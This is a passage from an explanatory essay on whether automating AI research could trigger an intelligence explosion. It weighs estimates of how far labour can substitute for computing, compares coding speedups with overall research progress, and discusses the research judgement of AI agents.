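F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing. The table shows how much research effort grows if AI greatly increases the labour while the computers stay the same, with γ set at a half for illustration.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
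|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with labour as half the work, so even unlimited labour can only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how computing per researcher changed as pay rose relative to the price of computing. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. Their second model counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ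 near zero would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements.

If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth on fixed hardware is that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, in which case even a fixed number of human researchers would be enough to cause it. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but values in that range would not be enough for explosive growth if σ is below 1.

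### Why the estimates conflict

Over the period, the price of a calculation fell steeply compared with wages, and the share of research spending that went to staff also fell. In the first model, the companies bought more computing as it became cheaper, which suggests that computing was replacing labour.

However, the largest AI models were also growing, and the cost of one experiment at close to their size rose faster than wages. In the second model, then, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to wages, which is how a company behaves when it can't do without something.

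Whitfill and Wu say that neither model is obviously right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate. Instead, the estimate changed completely.

The data contain only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The least reliable figure is research computing, which companies rarely publish. Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently,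 but the gap shows that outsiders know little about how the companies divide their computing.

Newer work has not settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing each team gets. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling both would double progress but doubling either alone would add very little, labour and computing are complements.

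*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks. In its model, better AI gets more research out of each computer and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect is important because the tasks are complements. By Amdahl's law, if people must do 20% of the work, unlimited help with the rest makes research at most five times faster, and cutting their share to 10% raises the limit to ten times. The model leaves out the computing that experiments need, so it can't show whether experiments would become the bottleneck.

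The best reply to the computing objection is that an AI that understood why a training method works might learn as much as people do from smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company that can learn what it needs from experiments at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this ratio as fixed because they assume AIs are no better than people at predicting full-size results from small experiments. If an AI could learn as much from experiments a tenth of that size, the same computers could run ten times as many. Nobody has measured whether current AI can learn from smaller experiments than people need, and Yudkowsky's guess about the sped-up researchers depends on it.

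### Coding skill and overall progress

AI has become much better at coding since 2025, so gains in coding can now be compared with gains in research as a whole. Claude's average speedup of Anthropic's small training program grew 17-fold between May 2025 and April 2026. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, which is still far less than a 17-fold gain.

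| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude's speedup of a small training program | From 3 to 52 times in eleven months |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many |
| Anthropic research staff's estimates of their own output with AI | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | No sustained doubling (Anthropic), about 2 times (METR) |

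The gains are generally smaller for research as a whole than for code. These figures cover different periods and groups of people, so the comparison is rough. If the eightfold rise in merged code reflects an eightfold speedup in coding, and that speedup caused all of a doubling in overall pace, Amdahl's law implies that coding originally took about 57% of the working time.

The training program is also unusually well suited to AI improvement, because a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing new architectures, where checking takes a lot of resources. Some gains are also limited by the hardware. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

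Ordinary software development shows a similar gap. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If the 180% rise means that coding became 2.8 times faster, Amdahl's law would give a 30% rise in releases if coding were about 36% of the work. Downloads seem to be limited instead by the time people have to use software. That limit matters less for AI research, because a company can benefit from a better training method even without customers.

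### Judgement and evaluation

These gaps suggest that the ability to decide what to try and judge whether it worked is scarcer than the ability to code. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

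Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them stricter. In both cases, though, the agents could build the experiments but not produce research that specialists accepted.

Other evidence is less one-sided. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas, and a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in both research taste and execution. They also report that in the developers' own tests, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. So AI's strengths and weaknesses do not divide neatly into coding and judgement. Debugging is part of coding, and it is difficult because the programmer has to work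 out what the system is doing and why.

Anthropic's test of research judgement, described earlier, also showed improvement. If that continues, judgement is only a temporary bottleneck, although faster coding can't remove it.

### What understanding was meant to cover

The best defence of Yudkowsky's proposal is that he used "understanding" to mean much more than skill with code. The later epochs in the 2002 paper require an AI to connect its source code to how well it thinks. A good AI researcher does something similar when she sees why a model keeps making a mistake and so knows which of twenty possible changes is worth a training run. On this reading, research judgement is a large part of what Yudkowsky called understanding. Present systems have gained only the lower levels of that understanding, so it is no surprise that making code easier to produce has had a limited effect.

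Suppose coding takes 40% of a project and testing twenty ideas takes the other 60%. An AI with better understanding at the higher levels might rule out all but three of the ideas in advance, without losing the best one.

| What changes | Time left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes free | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Three tests instead of twenty | 49% | 2.0 times |
| Both | 9% | 11 times |

The two changes achieve far more together than either does alone. If AI research works this way, the modest effect of coding agents so far is a poor guide to what would happen once AI could also choose experiments well.

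If this defence counts every skill that AI lacks as understanding, no evidence could count against the claim that understanding is the bottleneck. To make the claim testable, its defenders would have to say what better understanding should achieve. They could reasonably predict that an AI with better understanding would forecast the results of experiments more accurately and need fewer experiments for each discovery. Researchers could check this by asking a model to rank proposed changes to a training program before anyone runs them. If better rankings did not reduce the number of runs needed for each discovery, Chollet and the sceptics about computing power would have the stronger case.

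Yudkowsky also expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to find ways round limits that look fixed to us. He gave the example of someone in 1517 who is shown the design of an air conditioner and can't tell that it would cool a house, because they don't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Our failure to see a way round the need for computing power is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. He also warned against moving from "some experiments are necessary" to "a large number are necessary".

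That warning also applies in the other direction, since an AI that needs fewer experiments may still need many. In his own example, people needed more than intelligence to get from 1517 to the air conditioner. They learned how gases behave by experimenting on them.
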